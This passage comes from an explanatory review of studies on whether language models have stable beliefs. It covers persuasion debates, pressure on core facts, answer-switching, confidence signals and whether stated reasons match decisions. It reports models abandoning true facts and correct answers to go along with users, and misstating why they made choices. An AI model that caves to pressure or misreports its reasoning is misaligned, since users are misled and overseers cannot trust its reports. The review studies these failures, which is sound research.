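| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its statements in debate and persuasion. Statements mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Between 60.8% and 72.7% of GPT-5's statements changed, depending on the style of persuasion, but its behaviour changed about 40% to 44% of the time whatever the style.

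Even similar rates wouldn't show that statements and actions changed on the same questions. After the debates, GPT-5's two rates add up to less than 100% (95.3%), so in principle it could have changed its statements on one set of questions and its actions on another. The researchers also measured some of the behaviour through the model's statements about what it would do.

Grok's changes did not seem to depend on particular arguments. Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences in each conservative text that were closest in topic to the question, and Grok still changed its stated position 90% of the time, as it had with the full text. On Schwitzgebel's definition, a belief\* should be fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence, so this is evidence against Grok having settled beliefs on these questions. But most of the questions were about what people should do. In some, the "belief"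 was whether to go along with a risky request, and the answer may reflect a model's goals more than its view of the facts.

### Facts under social and sceptical pressure

Well-known facts ought to be harder to dislodge than opinions. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested five: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose most of these because giving one up would mean revising many other beliefs, which is similar to how Quine described the central beliefs in a person's system. The fact about Madrid is the least central of the five.

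The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model began by rejecting a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. They then pressed it in four ways, none of which offered evidence about the claim itself:

- They appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them over its training data.
- They argued that the model only repeats its data and can't check whether the data is right.
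- They used its earlier concessions against it.
- They criticised its style of arguing, for example by accusing it of conceding a point and then finding a graceful way out.

Every model eventually gave way on the facts. Appeals to trust were enough for the older models, but some of the newer ones resisted them and gave way only to long sceptical arguments about what they could know or how they were arguing.

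Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that these facts were not core beliefs for the models under the tested conditions. A person who can't answer a sceptic usually goes on believing that the Earth is round, although the researchers didn't test people with the same script. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement in at least one of five runs. If the runs were independent, a model that did this 10% of the time would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being counted. The study therefore shows that the models could give way, but not how often they do.

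It also tested only what the models said. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp, but a model that was only playing along could have written the same thing. The researchers could have asked it to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney, which would be far longer on the usual flat-Earth map than on a globe. If it planned the normal route, it would still be relying on the Earth being round.

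### Asking again and supplying an answer

Tran separated the attitude in a user's reply from any answer the reply contains. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong. Tran then sent different follow-up messages to the same first answers:

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected, out of 81 | Right answers lost, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
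| Agrees with the answer and asks for it again | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong but offers no other | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

Asking a model again rarely corrected a mistake. When Tran put the original question in a new chat, the model repeated all 81 of the errors that had remained after a second request, but stating the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95% of them. This pattern held across most of the models and question sets.

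Someone with a settled belief would also repeat her answer when asked again, because the question gives her no new evidence. Another person's answer is evidence, so it can be reasonable to change one's mind in response. But Qwen hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. It corrected 70% of its wrong answers when given the right one, but abandoned 65% of its right answers when given a wrong one. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did much better in a version where the user also said that its answer was wrong. It adopted the correct answer on 50 questions and gave up a right answer for a wrong one on only 8, as would be expected if it compared the suggestions with information it had already learned.

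### Four signals of confidence

Tran also measured the model's confidence in four ways at each turn:

- *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is.
- *Sequence likelihood* is the typical probability the model gives to each token of its answer.
- *The frozen probe* is Tran's probe for correct answers, fitted at the first turn and left unchanged after that.
- *Self-rated truth* is the probability that the model chooses "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false.

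For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the likelihood is

exp[(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n]

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, has a likelihood of 0.6. On average, the four signals changed as follows:

| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | Self-rated truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
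| Rejects the answer and states a wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Rejects the answer and states the correct one | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user simply asked again, the model's stated confidence fell while the likelihood and the probe's score rose. Tran concludes that a model's confidence in a conversation is not a single belief that better measurement would reveal.

The four signals can't all be good measures of one underlying confidence, but one of them might be, and self-rated truth is the best candidate. It rose by 0.15 when the model switched from a wrong answer to the user's correct one, and fell by 0.85 when the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one. In the second case, the model gave the user's answer while rating it as very probably false, which looks more like going along with the user than a change of mind. After these misleading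 messages, self-rated truth still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for stated confidence, 0.65 for the probe and 0.63 for likelihood.

Tran thinks self-rated truth mainly responds to contradiction. But the user also contradicted the model when supplying the correct answer, and the rating then rose if the model adopted that answer. These numbers come from one small model, and the pattern of signals differed in other models.

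The finding that the probe's score rises on repeated wrong answers is also limited. It held up in Qwen2.5-7B on questions that Tran had kept out of the probe's training. It held up only partly in Llama 3 8B, where the rise was smaller after Tran removed repeated text from the model's answers. It didn't hold up on new questions in the other four models.

### The reasons a model gives

A model may give the right advice but be wrong about why it gave it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other versions used public policies or pieces of software. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

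To find out what influenced the choices, they used 400 problems to fit a simple statistical model of each language model's behaviour:

score = b₀ + sum over attributes of (weight of attribute × difference between the options)

The formula in Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe then turns the score into a probability of choosing option A.

Suppose the weights are 0.9 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety, 0.3 for adherence and 0.5 for durability, and b₀ is 0. Drug A is two levels better than drug B on efficacy and one level better on safety, but two levels worse on adherence and one level worse on durability. The contributions are 1.8, 1.2, −0.6 and −0.5, which add up to 1.9, so the language model should choose drug A about 87% of the time. Freedman and Toni would say that efficacy drove the choice, because it contributed the most.

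On 100 new problems for each subject, the statistical model predicted the choices correctly 80.4% of the time, but the language model named the attribute that drove its choice only 61.0% of the time. That second rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it. The stated reasons weren't arbitrary, however. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models almost never named the replacement.

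Some of the mismatches are easy to excuse. In the example, naming safety could be a correct report of which attribute has the largest weight in general. In other cases, two attributes contributed almost equally. The stated reason was wrong in 42% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gap between the top two attributes, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap.

But in 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons disagreed, removing information about the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. Anyone who wanted to change a model's decision would therefore do better to look at its past choices than to ask it for its reason.

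The study is about priorities more than beliefs. A model that chooses the more effective drug and says it did so for safety may still be right about how safe each drug is. But it lacks knowledge of its own decision, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that models can introspect.

### Comparing reported probabilities with decisions

A better test of belief is to compare the probability a model gives for something with the decisions it makes about it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate chat, they asked the same models to diagnose the patient or defer. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children.

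If the reported probability captures everything the model believes about the diagnosis, an observer who knows that probability should not be able to predict illness any better by also seeing the model's decision. Suppose a model reports a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 50 of them as ill and 50 as healthy. If 20 of the first 50 turn out to be ill but only 10 of the second, the decisions contained information that was missing from the reported probabilities. Yamin and colleagues can run this test without knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, which avoids much of the problem of inferring beliefs and goals together.

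In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the models' decisions contained some information about who was ill that their reported probabilities left out. The difference was small for the stronger models. Adding the decisions to the reported probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models were hiding anything. A model that rounds both 28% and 33% to 30% may still act on the difference. The researchers also asked for the probability and the decision in separate chats, so the model may have reasoned its way to a different estimate in each.

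### Inferring a belief from choices

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models have beliefs that guide what they do. Smolin and Wilder infer a belief from many answers, because any one answer may reflect it imperfectly, and then test whether the inferred belief predicts the model's other answers.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease. The other 13 asked for decisions, most of which came with a rule. One rule was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another offered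 a bet that paid nine points if the patient had the disease and cost one point otherwise. If z is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

9z > 1 − z

that is, when z is above 10%. The two questions should therefore get the same answer.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number between 0 and 1, their z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For decisions with a threshold t, one version of their method predicts

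logit(probability of saying yes) = a + b × [logit(z) − logit(t)]

where logit(x) is log[x/(1 − x)], and a and b are constants that they estimate from other cases. If a is 0, b is 3 and the inferred z is 0.2, the model should say yes 92% of the time when the threshold is 10%, but only 11% of the time when it is one in three.

The researchers tested the method on new cases by inferring z from the answers about likelihood and using it to predict the decisions, then doing the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for question types and subject areas not used to fit the method. Weaker models were much less predictable and often gave different answers to equivalent questions, for instance by being more cautious when the decision was a bet.

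Weaker models read the same notes and were much less consistent, which suggests that z measures more than how ill the patient looks on paper. The predictions also did not improve when Smolin and Wilder allowed two numbers per case instead of one. For the best models, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So when a current model states a probability in answer to a plain question, with no pressure on it, the number is good evidence of what it will do.

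### Whether the results conflict

The findings about probabilities and reasons can both be true. A pharmacist may know how risky a drug is for a patient without knowing whether the patient's age or kidneys influenced her judgment more. Likewise, a model's estimate of a risk can guide its decisions even if the model misreports what influenced it. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a similar failure of self-knowledge, in which the probabilities a model stated for its own choices differed from those its choices implied.

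Differences in capability explain some of the rest. Tran's main results come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder also found that small models were much less coherent. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that telling smaller models a rate changed the estimate they reported but not what they did next, while showing them a record changed what they did next but not the estimate. Larger models' actions matched their reported estimates more closely.

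Capability can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 was one of the best models available when Geng and colleagues tested it, and it still changed its stated position in more than half of its debates. This is compatible with the results of Smolin and Wilder, who didn't try to change a model's answers. They tested whether the answers were consistent within one situation, while Geng and colleagues tested whether they stayed the same across situations. A model can therefore have a stable belief within one task and context but state a different one elsewhere.

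Researchers could connect these results by asking Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions before and after a long conversation. Suppose a model's answers about a patient first fit a z of 0.30. A user then insists, without evidence, that the patient is healthy, and the model lowers its stated probability to 0.05. If it still recommends screening at a threshold of 10%, its statement has changed but the estimate behind its decisions probably hasn't. If all its decisions now fit 0.05, its belief has changed, at least for this conversation. If no single number fits its answers any more, it no longer has a coherent belief about the patient.

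### Beliefs divided by context

People sometimes have a belief in one context and not in another. A nurse may know that Monday is a public holiday when she arranges childcare, yet book patients into a clinic that will be closed that day. We can explain both actions by saying that her belief guides her at home but not at work. Friedman and Duede's fragmented beliefs are of this kind. Similarly, the model might believe at the hospital that the painkiller harms weak kidneys, and believe on the customer line that it doesn't.

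Someone else might say that a model which contradicts itself like this has no belief about the drug at all. The two views predict different results:

| Test | If beliefs divide by context | If there is no belief |
|---|---|---|
| Use some of the model's answers on the customer line to predict its other answers and actions there | The predictions succeed | The predictions mostly fail |
| Give it a report of kidney injuries on the customer line | Its advice, doses and orders there change together | Some may change, but not in a way that fits one estimate |
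| Return it to the hospital's instructions | The earlier pattern comes back | There is no pattern to come back |

The predictions differ only if incoherence is the reason for denying that the model has beliefs. Shanahan could accept every result in the middle column and still say that the model only predicts text. A model instructed to act as though the drug were safe could also produce a consistent pattern on the customer line, so researchers would have to vary the model's incentives as well as the evidence.

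Dividing beliefs by context can also make the claim that a model has beliefs too easy to defend, because we could explain any contradiction by saying that the context had changed. If each of Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions counted as its own context, we could attribute 16 different beliefs about one patient to the model, and none would help us predict its answer to another question. The contexts have to be broad enough for a belief inferred from some answers to predict others, and researchers have to define the boundaries between contexts in advance.

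Smolin and Wilder found some evidence that a context can be as narrow as a single piece of reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers that followed different reasoning usually helped to predict one another, but less well than answers that followed the same reasoning. Each model seemed to have a tendency, shared across chats, to judge a case in a certain way, and each chat then adjusted that judgment.

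These results don't settle which agent holds the beliefs. Wilder asks in a separate essay whether a model that acts very differently in different personas is a platform for several agents, each with its own beliefs, or a single agent whose beliefs underlie all the personas. The first possibility resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation produces its own agent. If the model is one agent, a contradiction between its personas is evidence that its beliefs are incoherent or that it has none on the subject.

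Researchers could learn more by showing the model its advice from the hospital and from the customer line together, asking which is right, and then giving it new patients to treat. If it chose one answer and its doses and orders matched that answer, it would be resolving the conflict as the nurse does when a colleague points out that the clinic is on a public holiday and she moves her appointments. If it chose one answer but its doses still varied with the wording of each request, it would be harder to say that it had a belief about the drug in either context.
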